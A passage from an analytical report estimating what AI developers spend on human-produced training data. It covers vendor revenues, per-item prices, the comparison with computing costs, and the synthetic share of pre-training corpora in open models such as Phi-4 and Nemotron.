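| **Total** | **$3.3 billion** | **$10.5 billion** |

Mercor and Surge together account for $3.6 billion of the gap between the two totals, the largest share. If Surge's revenue had stayed at the $1.4 billion reported for 2025, the high total would fall to $8.9 billion. Neither total is a strict limit, because Surge's revenue may have fallen since 2024 and the table leaves out other vendors, such as Labelbox, Appen and Mechanize.

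### Where the totals could be wrong

The high total is based on a sales pace that vendors reached late in the year, so it exceeds total payments during 2026. If Mercor's sales grew steadily from the June rate to the October rate and then stayed flat, they would be about $1.4 billion for the second half and $2.0 billion for the whole year. Using $2.0 billion instead of $3.0 billion for both Mercor and Surge, and applying the 91% share to the sum, lowers the high total to $7.7 billion. Payments during 2026 probably lie between the low total and $7.7 billion.

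Confusing gross with net revenue could cause a larger error. When a vendor charges $100 for a lawyer's work and pays the lawyer $67, it can record revenue of $100 (gross) or $33 (net). Dina and Sacra both warn that Mercor's headline figures are gross, which matters to an investor who wants to know what the company keeps. But gross revenue is the right measure of what developers spend, and using a vendor's net revenue would make the estimate too low. Contrary Research labels the figures for Mercor, Handshake and micro1 as gross but doesn't say which kind Surge, Scale and Turing use. If Surge's $1.2 billion were net and it paid out two thirds of its sales, its customers would have paid $3.6 billion. That seems unlikely, because Contrary Research lists annotators' pay as Surge's largest cost, and net revenue would already exclude that pay.

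Vendors sometimes buy from each other, so the same dollar can appear in two companies' revenue. *Who's making the most money in AI?* reports that Mercor entered the data business because Scale asked it for 1,200 software engineers in early 2024. Mercor's run rate at the end of 2024 was $34.6 million, so even if Scale had been its only customer, double counting would have come to only about 4% of Scale's revenue. Nothing public shows how common such deals are now. If vendors spent a tenth of their revenue on one another, the high total would be about $1 billion too high.

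Data vendors also sell to customers outside AI development, which is a small but growing problem for estimating developers' spending from vendors' revenues. Mercor's fundraising documents list the financial companies Ramp, Blue Owl and Citi as customers, Surge sells to the US Army and Air Force, and Scale has worked for General Motors. Announcing Mercor's latest funding in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, Foody (2026) writes that large technology companies, application makers and the Fortune 500 are adopting what Mercor built for frontier labs. Mercor expects that by 2028 it will earn more from AI start-ups and large corporations than from model developers. If that happens, growth in Mercor's revenue will no longer show that developers are spending more.

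Developers buy some human data to test models, and nobody can cleanly separate it from training data. For one coding benchmark that Mercor built with the software company Cognition, engineers wrote 500 to 1,000 lines of ordinary system logs for a single task, hid 10 to 20 lines of symptoms among them and prepared a reference repair. A developer can use such a task to measure a model or, after some processing, to train one. Paid evaluation work counts as human data, so it belongs in the totals, but including it means the totals overstate spending on training data alone. The totals also include software. Mercor bought Deeptune, whose team had recreated hundreds of business applications for agents to practise in. Mercor also told investors that its gross margin would rise from 33% to 56% by 2030. If it does, less of each dollar that developers spend with Mercor will pay for human work.

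Vendors' revenues don't include what developers pay their own employees to produce data. Cohere, one of Surge's first customers, moved its annotation in-house in 2023. Insiders told 虎嗅网 that nine in ten of DeepSeek's researchers work on data, and that model developers have whole teams label data while they wait for computing time. Their pay is part of the expense of producing human data, but it looks like ordinary research salaries. If a developer dropped its vendors and hired the same experts, it would appear from vendors' accounts to have stopped spending on human data.

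### Vendors' claims about developers' budgets

Data vendors also make direct statements about what their customers spend. The best known is attributed to Manu Sharma, the chief executive of Labelbox. In mid-2025, the host of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution introduced Sharma in the episode *The Data Factory* and cited him as saying that every Western frontier lab was spending over $1 billion a year on training data. The host disclosed that Labelbox was sponsoring the show. A few months later, *Foreign influence risks in the AI data annotation sector* (Hovde, 2025) stated that each leading lab was spending roughly $1 billion a year on annotation companies, a narrower category than training data.

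We can test Sharma's claim against vendors' revenues. If it were right, even five labs, say OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, would have spent more than $5 billion between them. The available revenue figures for 2025 are about $1.4 billion for Surge, $870 million for Scale if it had lost no customers, $361 million for Mercor, $410 million for Invisible, $375 million for Snorkel, $300 million for Turing and $100 million for micro1. These add up to $3.8 billion, including sales to customers other than the five labs. Handshake and the smaller vendors would have to add about $1.2 billion to reach $5 billion. Anthropic's accounts also suggest that its budget was well under $1 billion a year in early 2025. So if the claim meant purchases from vendors, it was almost certainly wrong that every lab spent $1 billion, although one or two may well have. Sharma could be right if the $1 billion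 also covers licences and developers' own staff.

The December 2025 feature *Feeding the machine* reports a still higher estimate from investors and insiders, who put labs' 2025 spending at more than $10 billion, most of it from about five companies. The feature acknowledges that there are no good statistics. The estimate is over two and a half times the total of the vendors' figures for the year. Environments, licensed material and in-house work might account for some of the difference, but at more than $6 billion, it is a lot for them to explain.

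Contrary Research also estimates the market at $35 billion to $70 billion. It starts from almost $700 billion of capital spending by the largest US cloud companies, assumes half of that goes on computing, and takes 10% to 20% of that half as spending on data. The 10% to 20% comes from the chief executive of Turing, which, as Contrary Research notes, sells data. The starting figure is also a problem, because cloud companies build many of the data centres it covers to run finished models for customers. Even the bottom of the range is more than three times the high total. Conventional market reports give estimates that are too low. One puts the whole data-labelling market at $2.6 billion in 2026, but the cautious figures for Mercor and Surge alone add up to nearly that much.

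Nearly everyone who offers a number has something to gain from it. Vendors benefit from a market that looks large, because investors will pay more for a stake in them. Mercor's $2 billion run rate became public in the same week as its talks about a $20 billion valuation. Surge's revenue of more than $1 billion was reported while the company was seeking its first outside capital (SiliconANGLE, 2025, citing Reuters). Mercor also told 虎嗅网 that frontier labs have produced only 2% to 5% of the data they need, a claim that helps it attract investors and customers. Hovde argues that US officials should watch the industry more closely, and an estimate of a billion dollars per lab strengthens that argument.

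In its longest-range forecast, Mercor told prospective investors to expect almost $69 billion of revenue in 2030, with less than a third (under $23 billion) coming from foundation-model companies. OpenAI forecasts that its own data costs that year will be about $8 billion. If the foundation-model share were close to a third, model developers would have to spend about three times OpenAI's entire data budget on Mercor alone.

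Developers and vendors can also have reasons to prefer a low figure. A developer that discloses a large budget encourages vendors to raise their prices and gives competitors a hint about its training methods. Surge faces a class action over unpaid wages, so it has reason not to publicize how much it earns from its annotators' work. The Chinese estimate is harder to interpret, but its sources may have had reasons to inflate it. The entrepreneurs who passed it on sell data and gain from seeming to have a big new market, and the executives who supplied it may have wanted American vendors to take their orders seriously.

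Mercor's half-year revenue is more reliable than any of these statements, because it covers a completed period and comes from the company's financial documents.

### Dividing the total

An equal split among six developers would give each about $550 million from the low total or $1.75 billion from the high total, though neither average describes an actual company. Only a few contracts are public. Meta paid Surge $150 million in 2024, Google's contract with Surge grew to more than $100 million a year, and Google had planned to pay Scale about $200 million in 2025. The two Surge contracts come to about an eighth of Surge and Scale's combined 2024 revenue, and the buyers behind the rest are unknown.

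The shares also change quickly, because most labs buy from several vendors at once and can move work between them within weeks. OpenAI dropped Surge in 2025 but kept buying from Mercor and Invisible, so someone who had seen only Surge's accounts would have concluded that OpenAI was cutting back. Palazzolo notes that vendors' customers have at times actually reduced their spending, and that Scale missed its revenue and profit targets. A Mercor vice-president told 虎嗅网 that the company designs some datasets with a single lab for that lab's exclusive use and sells others to several customers, which spreads the experts' pay over several invoices.

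It is also impossible to tell how much of the total is preference data, because no vendor publishes sales by type and a single project may combine several types. Surge sells preference data in the form of comparisons between answers, along with demonstrations, rubrics, adversarial testing and environments, and by August 2026 it was marketing environments as its biggest product. Preference data could be half of the industry's sales or a twentieth. Spending on it may even have fallen while vendors' revenues multiplied, because most of what they have added since 2024 is other kinds of work.

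## What counts and prices imply, and the comparison with computing costs

A third way to estimate what a developer spends on human data is to multiply the number of items it collected by the price per item. This requires only a count from a technical report and a market price, not access to anyone's accounts. It can also give a separate estimate for preference data, which is not possible from vendors' revenues. But the count and the price must refer to the same unit, which is easy to get wrong.

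### Llama 2

The method works best for Llama 2, which is now more than three years old. *Llama 2* (2023), the paper Meta published with the models, reports that the company collected 1,418,091 preference comparisons. Workers wrote their own prompts, compared answers from two versions of the model and rated how much better the chosen one was. Meta collected the comparisons in weekly batches so that it could train the reward model on answers from the latest version. The paper also gives a total of 2,919,326 comparisons, but about half of those come from public datasets that Meta didn't commission.

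Published prices for a single comparison vary widely. *The Economics of Alignment*, a post on a personal blog, uses $0.30 for a simple choice by a non-expert and $0.67 for a complex one. Nathan Lambert, who also wrote the textbook on human feedback, puts the price at about $5 to $20 in his newsletter Interconnects (*The state of post-training in 2025*, 2025), and the price of a model's judgement at less than a cent.

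| Price per comparison | Cost of Llama 2's 1,418,091 comparisons |
|---|---|
| $0.30 | $0.4 million |
| $0.67 | $1.0 million |
| $5 | $7.1 million |
| $20 | $28.4 million |

The lower prices seem too low for this work. Llama 2's answers averaged 234 tokens, or about 175 words, so a worker had to write a short prompt and read two answers, some 350 words in total, before choosing one. If that took four minutes, a price of 67 cents would come to about $10 an hour, which would have to cover the worker's pay and the vendor's quality checks and profit. Lambert also has some experience as a buyer, since Lambert's team at the AI company Hugging Face once tried a small contract of this kind. A range of $7 million to $28 million is therefore more believable than anything under $1 million.

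Lambert's estimates for Llama 2 show how much a cost estimate depends on the unit. On the day of the release, Interconnects put the cost of the preference data at $20 million to $25 million. Within days, Lambert cut this to about $8 million, explaining in Interconnects' *Llama 2 follow-up* that he had confused prompts with turns. Dialogues in Meta's data averaged 3.9 turns, and workers made a comparison at each turn. The $8 million estimate therefore works out to $5.64 per comparison, or about $22 per dialogue. Multiplying the price per dialogue by the number of comparisons would give a total almost four times too high.

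A later issue of Interconnects raised the estimate again, putting Meta's spending on preference data for the final model alone at $10 million to $20 million or more. In 2025 Lambert gave the same range for all of Llama 2's post-training, including staff. Both estimates can be right only if preference data made up nearly the whole cost. Lambert is well informed and had an exact count, yet his published figures for the same purchase range from $8 million to $25 million.

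The count of comparisons leaves out the 27,540 demonstrations that Meta also collected, which would add $2.8 million at $100 each. Meta stopped there because the model's own answers were often as good as the workers', and it put more of its annotation effort into comparisons. Developers also pay for data that they never use. Lambert's textbook describes a small preference contract that cost about $500,000 over six weeks, with much of the early data thrown out. Lambert suspects that millions of dollars' worth of such data never reaches a final model. At $5 to $20 per comparison, Llama 2's comparisons would have cost as much as 14 to 57 of those small contracts.

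### After Llama 2

Meta stopped giving a usable count less than a year later. Its model card for the first Llama 3 models (April 2024) mentions "over 10M human-annotated examples" but doesn't divide them into comparisons, demonstrations and other types. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (July 2024) gives the mix of the comparisons (82% general English, 7% coding, and the rest other languages and reasoning) but no total.

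Even if all ten million examples were preference data, the cost would be unclear. The paper counts a prompt with one answer as an example, so a comparison of two answers makes two examples, and its dialogues averaged 3.8 turns. If the model card counts the same way, ten million examples are five million comparisons, from about 1.3 million dialogues. A price of $5 would then bring the total to $50 million if charged per example, $25 million if charged per comparison, or $6.6 million if charged per dialogue. For some comparisons, the worker also wrote a third answer by improving the better of the first two, which takes longer than just choosing and presumably costs more.

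Lambert estimates that all of post-training for Llama 3.1, the version in the July paper, cost over $50 million. He assumes a post-training team of roughly 200 people and about as much preference data as for Llama 2. If Meta did use that amount of preference data, most of the ten million examples were either not comparisons or were pieces of a much smaller number of dialogues.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have published too little about the preference data behind GPT-4, Claude and Gemini for anyone to try the calculation. OpenAI and Anthropic used to be more open. *Llama 2* lists 176,625 comparisons from an OpenAI project on summarization and 166,353 from Anthropic's early work on helpful and harmless assistants. Even a total would no longer be enough, because outsiders don't know what share of the preference judgements for the latest models comes from people rather than AI.

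### Prices in 2026

Prices are easier to find than counts, and their range has widened as developers have turned to experts. Goldman's *The hidden reason AI costs are soaring* (2024) recalls the criticism of OpenAI for using outsourced Kenyan labellers, who earned less than $2 an hour, to help make ChatGPT less toxic. By October 2026, recruiters were advertising up to $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys, $170 for condensed matter physicists and up to $120 for software engineers, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report.

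The $400 an hour is the maximum in a job listing, and few workers earn close to it. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* compares the median rates that platforms advertise. For law, medicine and finance roles open to US residents, the median advertised rate on 4 December 2026 was $300 an hour at Surge AI and $24 at Volga Partners. EconoTimes' *AI Training Listings Offer Civil Rights Attorneys Up to $400 an Hour* (2026) mentions a radiologist who earned about as much in an hour as another contractor did in a week.

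Mercor told reporters that about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week, 凤凰网 reports. It paid contractors an average of $15.7 million a week in the first half of 2026, or roughly $520 per person, though the average would be somewhat higher if fewer people worked there in that period. At $45 an hour, the starting rate in one copywriting advertisement, $520 pays for nearly twelve hours of work, but at $400 it pays for only an hour and twenty minutes. So most people on the platform work few hours or earn far less than the rates in the headlines, and probably both.

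Turning an hourly rate into a price per item requires a guess about how long each item takes. Suppose that writing a prompt, an ideal answer and a rubric takes three hours. A copywriter on $45 an hour would earn $135. If the vendor passes on two thirds of what it charges to the worker, as Mercor does, the developer would pay about $200. The same task from an attorney on $400 an hour would cost the developer $1,800. That is more than 2,500 times the price of a 67-cent comparison, yet a technical report might call both a "human-annotated example".

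Sellers in China quote prices by the item. People in the industry told 虎嗅网 that a recorded user trajectory, the sequence of steps someone took in an application, can sell for 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (roughly $140 to $420). At those prices, an order for 10,000 trajectories would cost 10 million to 30 million yuan ($1.4 million to $4.2 million). A record of the complete process of a workplace task can sell for about 10,000 yuan. Sellers base such prices on what the experts' time is worth and how long the work takes, then add the cost of organizing the tasks, building environments and checking for errors. Some tasks have rubrics of more than a hundred criteria, which raises the price further.

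These are prices quoted by unnamed insiders, and actual deals may have been cheaper. Some trajectories also come from an app's ordinary users, whom nobody paid to train a model, so buying them is spending on data but not on human data. A buyer may also turn 100,000 purchased items into 300,000 training examples by changing their form. Multiplying the developer's count of examples by the vendor's price would then give three times what the developer actually paid.

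### The claim that human data costs more than computing

Developers now plausibly pay more for human data than for the computing used to train models on it, because experts are expensive. The best-known argument for this is Zhu and Kang's 2025 blog post, *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, which estimates that data labelling cost about 3.1 times as much as computing in 2024.

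The top half of that ratio is the estimated 2024 revenue of the main data vendors, such as Scale, Surge, Mercor and Labelbox. The bottom half is the computing cost of the final training runs for six models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Mistral Large, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 2. Zhu and Kang call this the marginal cost, because it leaves out earlier research and the construction of data centres. Scale's $870 million and Surge's $1.2 billion already come to nearly $2.1 billion, and the other two were much smaller. If the post used similar revenues, the ratio implies a computing cost of

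$2.1 billion / 3.1 = $0.68 billion

or an average of about $113 million for each model.

The vendors' revenues and the computing figure cover different things. The revenues cover every customer, model and experiment. Google was a large customer of both Scale and Surge, so its payments are in the revenues, but none of its Gemini models is in the computing figure. DeepSeek's model is in the computing figure, although DeepSeek may have bought little or nothing from these American vendors. The revenues are also the full price of the data, including data bought for failed projects, while the computing figure excludes failed projects.

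Some of the errors understate spending on human data. The four named vendors weren't the whole industry, and developers' own staff also produce data. Preference data also goes stale as a model changes, so a developer has to buy much of it again for each new model, which makes it more like a marginal cost than it first appears. But these points don't make it valid to compare an industry's total sales with the cost of the last step in making six products.

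Zhu and Kang also report that data labelling costs grew 88-fold from 2023 to 2024, while computing costs grew 1.3-fold. The 88-fold figure can't describe total spending. If the 2024 total was $2.1 billion, the 2023 total would have been $24 million, and Meta's preference data for Llama 2, which Lambert estimates cost $8 million, would have made up about a third of it. Zhu and Kang explain that the growth is "largely driven by Mercor", which reportedly went from $1 million to $100 million in annualized revenue. But an extra $99 million can't account for most of a rise from $24 million to $2.1 billion. The figure may instead be an average of the companies' separate growth rates, which would give a tiny start-up as much weight as Scale. Zhu and Kang don't expect such growth to continue.

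### Which computing costs to count

A final training run is a small part of what a developer spends on computing for research. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, a study by Denain and Wu (2026) for Epoch AI, compares three companies. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024, and 9.6% of that went on the final runs of released models. For the Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax, which disclosed their research computing when they sold shares in Hong Kong, the figures were 12.3% and 22.6%. The rest went on experiments, unreleased models, and generating synthetic data.

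For the two Chinese companies, Denain and Wu had to estimate the cost of the final runs from the number of arithmetic operations in each:

Cost = operations / (chip's peak operations per second × share of peak achieved × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

The estimates assume that a chip costs $1.50 to $3 an hour and runs well below its peak speed, and they compare each period's spending with models released about three months later. The results are uncertain. For example, MiniMax's share falls to about 12% if its video models are excluded.

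If final runs are a fraction of research computing, multiplying the ratio of 3.1 by that fraction shows what happens when the bottom half includes all research computing:

| Computing costs in the bottom half | Data cost per dollar of computing |
|---|---|
| Final runs only | $3.10 |
| All research, if final runs are 22.6% of it (MiniMax) | $0.70 |
| All research, if final runs are 12.3% of it (Z.ai) | $0.38 |
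| All research, if final runs are 9.6% of it (OpenAI) | $0.30 |

The claim reverses in every case. OpenAI's share is probably the best guide, because most of the six models came from companies that were also spending heavily at the frontier. A simpler check doesn't need such an assumption. All of these vendors' customers together paid $2.1 billion in 2024, less than half of what OpenAI alone spent on research computing.

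OpenAI forecast that it would spend about $1 billion on data in 2025. That is twice the roughly $500 million it spent on final training runs in 2024, but only a fifth of what it spent on research computing that year. The fraction for 2025 was probably lower. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's total computing spending has been tripling each year. If research computing grew at that pace, it would have reached $15 billion in 2025, and $1 billion would be about 7% of that.

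Zhu and Kang also compare data and computing costs for two individual models, where the choice of which computing cost to use matters even more. MiniMax-M1's reinforcement learning used about 140,000 samples and cost about $500,000 in computing. At an assumed $100 per sample, the data would have cost $14 million, or 28 times as much. But MiniMax spent $141 million on research computing in the year around the model's release, so the data would have cost about a tenth of that. It is also doubtful that MiniMax spent $14 million on the data, because Zhu and Kang say the $100 applies if a person rather than another model labelled the sample, and 虎嗅网 reports that MiniMax has only recently begun to set up a process for buying data.

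The second model, SkyRL-SQL, translates questions into database queries. Its training took $360 of computing and 600 annotations, which Zhu and Kang value at about $60,000, or 167 times as much. According to Manning's *Appendix C. Practical Issues*, a textbook appendix on the costs of post-training, developing a training recipe can easily take 10 to 100 times the computing of the last few runs. Even at 100 times, the computing for SkyRL-SQL would cost only $36,000. So for a small project with hand-made data, human data can cost more than computing, whether or not the computing used in development is counted.

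For a final run alone, the claim may hold for large models too. According to Meta's model card, pre-training the first Llama 3 models took 7.7 million chip-hours, which would cost between $12 million and $23 million at Denain and Wu's hourly prices. At $5 per unit, the ten million human-annotated examples would cost from $6.6 million to $50 million, depending on what counts as an example. Human data probably cost Meta about as much as the final run, or more, but we can't be sure because the unit is so uncertain.

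Zhu and Kang expected data costs to keep growing quickly while growth in computing costs slowed. Since then, computing costs have grown faster than data costs. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. All model developers together probably paid data vendors less than $10 billion in all of 2026. Part of Anthropic's computing serves customers, so these figures don't compare data spending with research computing alone. But vendors' sales to developers have at most roughly quadrupled since 2024, while Anthropic's computing spending would have grown about sixteenfold in the same two years at the growth rate Epoch AI reports.

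### What the training text would cost to replace

Kandpal and Raffel (2025), in *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*, find much higher ratios, of 10 to 1,000 for most of the 64 language models they study. Zhu and Kang estimate what developers paid for human data, whereas Kandpal and Raffel estimate what it would cost to have people write all the text in a training set from scratch. Developers collected most of that text from the web without paying its writers.

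Their method is also a count times a price, with words as the items. They assume that a person writes 30 words a minute without stopping to think and earns $3.85 an hour, the median minimum wage across 167 countries:

Cost = words / (30 × 60) × $3.85

A textbook of 300,000 words would take 167 hours and cost $642. Meta trained the first Llama 3 models on over 15 trillion tokens, or about 11 trillion words, so by this formula the text would have cost around $24 billion, an expense that does not appear in Meta's accounts. That figure is more than a thousand times the computing cost of the pre-training run, and more than twice the highest estimate of what all developers will pay data vendors in 2026.

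Kandpal and Raffel chose a low wage and a fast writing speed so that critics couldn't accuse them of inflating the total. Their formula gives $85,560 for the Encyclopaedia Britannica, but the 15th edition cost $32 million to produce, not counting printing. They want to show how much developers owe to unpaid writers. They find that for eight of ten organizations, paying even these low wages would take more than a tenth of a year's revenue.

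The low wage doesn't make the estimate low in every respect, because the estimate also values text at what it would cost to replace, and that choice matters more. A writer who licenses an existing article for training has already done the work and can still sell the article to readers and other developers, so would probably accept much less than the cost of writing it again. Replacement cost is therefore a poor guide to what developers would pay if the law required them to license all their text, and no guide to what they pay now.

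## The synthetic share of pre-training data

Having a model rewrite a pre-training corpus costs far less than paying people to write one. No frontier developer has published how much of its pre-training text comes from models, but several developers of open models have published enough for an outsider to calculate their share. The results range from about 15% to 100%, because both the recipes and the units of measurement differ.

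### Phi-4 as a worked example

The clearest data table is two years old. Abdin, Eldan and colleagues (2024), in *Phi-4 Technical Report*, describe a 14-billion-parameter model that Microsoft pre-trained on about 10 trillion tokens. They list five sources of text and the number of epochs, or passes, that the model made through each:

| Source | Fraction of training | Unique tokens | Epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
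| Web pages | 15% | 1,300 billion | 1.2 |
| Web pages rewritten by a model | 15% | 290 billion | 5.2 |
| Purely synthetic text | 40% | 290 billion | 13.8 |
| Code | 20% | 820 billion | 2.4 |
| Acquired sources, such as books and papers | 10% | 580 billion | 1.7 |

The columns are consistent with each other. For purely synthetic text, 290 billion × 13.8 is 4.0 trillion, or 40% of 10 trillion, and the other rows agree to within rounding. Adding up the two rows of model-written text gives two very different shares:

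Share of tokens seen = 40% + 15% = 55%

Share of unique tokens = (290 + 290) / 3,280 = 18%

The gap arises because the model was trained on the purely synthetic text almost 14 times and on the ordinary web pages barely more than once. Abdin and colleagues write that synthetic data "constitutes the bulk of the training data", which is true only if repeated tokens are counted each time.

Both shares are lower limits, because the code row mixes human and synthetic code in unstated proportions. If all the code were synthetic, the shares would be 75% and 43%. The truth is probably much closer to the lower limits. Elsewhere in the report, Abdin and colleagues put their synthetic datasets at about 400 billion tokens, 110 billion more than the table has in its synthetic row. If the other 110 billion are in the code row, the shares are 58% and 21%. (They may also be text that Microsoft generated and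 then left out.)

Microsoft's phi-1.5, an earlier model in the same family, was trained on a much smaller dataset, but a higher share of it was synthetic. *Textbooks Are All You Need II* (2023) reports that the only non-synthetic data was 6 billion tokens of filtered code, out of roughly 27 billion, so about 78% of the unique tokens were synthetic.

### Shares for newer open models

In its model card for Nemotron 3 Ultra, a 550-billion-parameter model, NVIDIA (2026) reports a training corpus of 14.8 trillion tokens and lists each synthetic pre-training dataset. The stated sizes add up to 1.6 trillion tokens, or 11% of the corpus. But about 20 entries give the size as "Undisclosed", and other documents show that these datasets are large.

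In *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA's researchers describe applying five rewriting prompts to fairly good web pages from 110 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. This produced 2.1 trillion tokens. NVIDIA had already rewritten its best web pages, and the developers behind *Loop the Loopies!* (2026) report that a 16% sample of one such set came to 197 billion tokens, so the whole set has about 1.2 trillion. NVIDIA's synthetic collections on specialized subjects add another 0.66 trillion:

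(2.1 + 1.2 + 0.66) / 14.8 = 27%

This figure assumes the corpus includes both sets of rewritten pages in full. It is still a lower limit, because it leaves out synthetic code and several smaller sets.

The 27% refers to unique tokens, and NVIDIA trained the model on 20 trillion tokens in all, so it repeated some of the data. In the text of *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), NVIDIA counts filtered and synthetic web pages together, as about 49% of the first 15 trillion tokens and 38% of the last 5 trillion. The paper's charts separate them, as do those in *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), which covers a smaller model. But some of the synthetic text is outside the web categories, in others such as question-and-answer data.

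For Arcee's Trinity Large, the only figure available is the amount of synthetic text generated. DatologyAI produced about 6.5 trillion tokens of rewritten web text, 1 trillion of multilingual text and 0.8 trillion of code. The full mix had 20 trillion tokens, and Arcee trained the model on a proportional sample of 17 trillion. If everything DatologyAI generated went into the mix once, the synthetic share was about 40%, but *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* doesn't confirm this. Solar Open's developers generated 4.5 trillion tokens for a training run of about 20 trillion, so the same calculation gives about 23%.

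Developers may not train on all the text they generate. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) reports that NVIDIA generated 2.83 trillion tokens in 22 Indian languages. The training stage that used this text ran for only 100 billion tokens. Of those, 10 billion were in Indian languages, including some human-written text, so the stage used less than 0.4% of what NVIDIA had generated. NVIDIA released the rest for other developers to use.

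The most detailed recent accounts come from a German consortium that trained a model called Soofi S on about 27 trillion tokens. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek and colleagues, 2026) lists the model's data sources and how often the consortium repeated each one. The data pool for the first and longest training phase holds 23.05 trillion tokens, counting repeats. It includes 2.1 trillion tokens of web text that NVIDIA rewrote and 1.35 trillion tokens of synthetic science and reasoning text, which together make up 15% of the pool.

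That 15% depends on a narrow definition of synthetic data. The same pool has 1.57 trillion tokens in question-and-answer format, which Droste and colleagues describe as largely synthetic. Including them raises the share to 22%. The pool also has 1.28 trillion tokens of code that NVIDIA extracted from web pages and cleaned up with the help of a language model. Droste and colleagues treat this as real code rather than synthetic data, but NVIDIA's model card lists it under synthetic datasets. Including it as well raises the share to 27%, which still excludes machine-translated German and several kinds of model-written code.

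The synthetic share reaches 100% in some small models. *It's All Training* (2026) describes the Baguettotron models, which have up to 600 million parameters in their standard form and were trained only on a synthetic dataset called SYNTH. Even this data has human origins, since an earlier release of SYNTH expanded on 58,698 articles from Wikipedia and Wikibooks.

| Model | Date | Tokens | Synthetic share | Unit | Source |
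|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baguettotron-600M | September 2026 | about 0.16 trillion | 100% | Tokens seen | *It's All Training* |
| Soofi S, first phase | July 2026 | 23.05 trillion | at least 15% | Tokens in the pool, with repeats | Droste and colleagues |
| Loopies, late phase only | July 2026 | 1.26 trillion | at least 40% | Tokens in the pool | *Loop the Loopies!* |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | June 2026 | 14.8 trillion | at least 27% | Unique tokens | NVIDIA, with sizes from two other reports |
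| Trinity Large | February 2026 | 20 trillion | about 40%, if all generated text went in once | Tokens in the mix | *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* |
| Solar Open | January 2026 | about 20 trillion | about 23%, on the same assumption | Tokens in the mix | *Solar Open Technical Report* |
| Phi-4 | December 2024 | 10 trillion | at least 55% | Tokens seen | Abdin and colleagues |
| Phi-4 | December 2024 | 3.28 trillion | at least 18% | Unique tokens | Abdin and colleagues |
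| phi-1.5 | September 2023 | about 0.027 trillion | about 78% | Unique tokens | *Textbooks Are All You Need II* |

The figure for Loopies covers only a pool of data for the end of pre-training, so it shouldn't stand in for a whole run.

### Reports that mention synthetic data without a share

The developers of the best-known Chinese open models mostly disclose less. In the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), Alibaba's Qwen team writes that it used earlier Qwen models to synthesize "trillions" of tokens for a 36-trillion-token corpus. Two trillion would be about 6% of the corpus, and ten trillion about 28%. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2* (2025) describes rewriting text on general knowledge and mathematics for a 15.5-trillion-token run, but gives no amount. Z.ai's report on GLM-4.5 (2025) gives one relevant number, 500 billion tokens of synthetic reasoning data in a run of about 23 trillion. That sets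 a lower limit of about 2% on the synthetic share, which is too low to be of much use.

Two developers appear to have used almost no synthetic data in pre-training. The Allen Institute for AI's data table for the main pre-training stage of Olmo 3 (2025) lists web pages, PDFs, code, mathematics and reference works. The institute added synthetic data mainly in mid-training. In material accompanying the 2025 *Nature* version of its DeepSeek-R1 paper, DeepSeek stated that it had not deliberately put synthetic data into the pre-training of DeepSeek-V3.

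None of these figures reflects *distillation*, in which a smaller model learns to match a larger one's predictions. NVIDIA trained Nemotron 3.5 Lightning this way for 1 trillion tokens. For each token, the training objective gave 90% of its weight to matching the larger model's probabilities and 10% to predicting the actual next token. Most of what the model learned from would therefore have been another model's output even if people had written all the text.

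### What frontier developers have said

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have all acknowledged training on model-generated data, but none of their statements gives the share of pre-training data that is synthetic. Anthropic's statement doesn't separate pre-training from later stages. Google's model card for Gemini 3 Pro (2025) lists AI-generated synthetic data alongside crawled pages, licensed data and user data.

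At the launch of GPT-5 in August 2025, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI said that the company had used earlier models such as o3 to create teaching material for the new one. Bubeck had worked on Phi-4 at Microsoft, but GPT-5's synthetic share can't be inferred from Phi-4's, because he didn't say how much of the material OpenAI used, and it may have gone into a late stage of training.

Elon Musk made the most sweeping statement, writing in June 2025 that xAI would use its Grok model to rewrite "the entire corpus of human knowledge" and then retrain on the result. Taken literally, this would bring the synthetic share close to 100%. But it was a plan in a social media post, and xAI's model card for Grok 4, published later that summer, mentions "internally generated data" as only one of several sources.

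Meta's paper *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* breaks down the pre-training data by subject into roughly 50% general knowledge, 25% mathematics and reasoning, 17% code and 8% multilingual text. Any of these categories could include synthetic text, so the breakdown doesn't show how much of the data is synthetic.

### Why open models are weak evidence

The average for open models is an unreliable way to fill this gap, because those models are far from independent of each other. Soofi S and Loopies both use NVIDIA's rewritten web pages. *Motif 3* (2026) attributes about 70% of its model's 12.5 trillion pre-training tokens to NVIDIA's releases. Several of the shares in the table therefore partly reflect the same decision by NVIDIA to rewrite web pages and give them away.

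Frontier developers can also license archives, scan books and train on their users' conversations, so they may have less need for synthetic text. But they could easily afford to generate more of it. NVIDIA reduced the computing time for translating text into Indian languages to 0.335 chip-hours per million tokens of English input. At that rate, translating a trillion tokens takes 335,000 chip-hours, which costs between $0.5 million and $1 million at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Quality checks and a larger model would add to this, but even ten times as much would be a tiny expense for a company that spends billions on computing.

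There is also a selection effect, because teams that are proud of their synthetic data have a reason to describe it, and some of them have something to sell. DatologyAI sells data curation, and NVIDIA sells the chips used to generate the text. Frontier developers have reasons to stay quiet, because their data mix is a trade secret and a large synthetic share might lead people to ask whose models wrote it. I can't see a good way to correct for any of this, up or down.

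### What mixing experiments rule out

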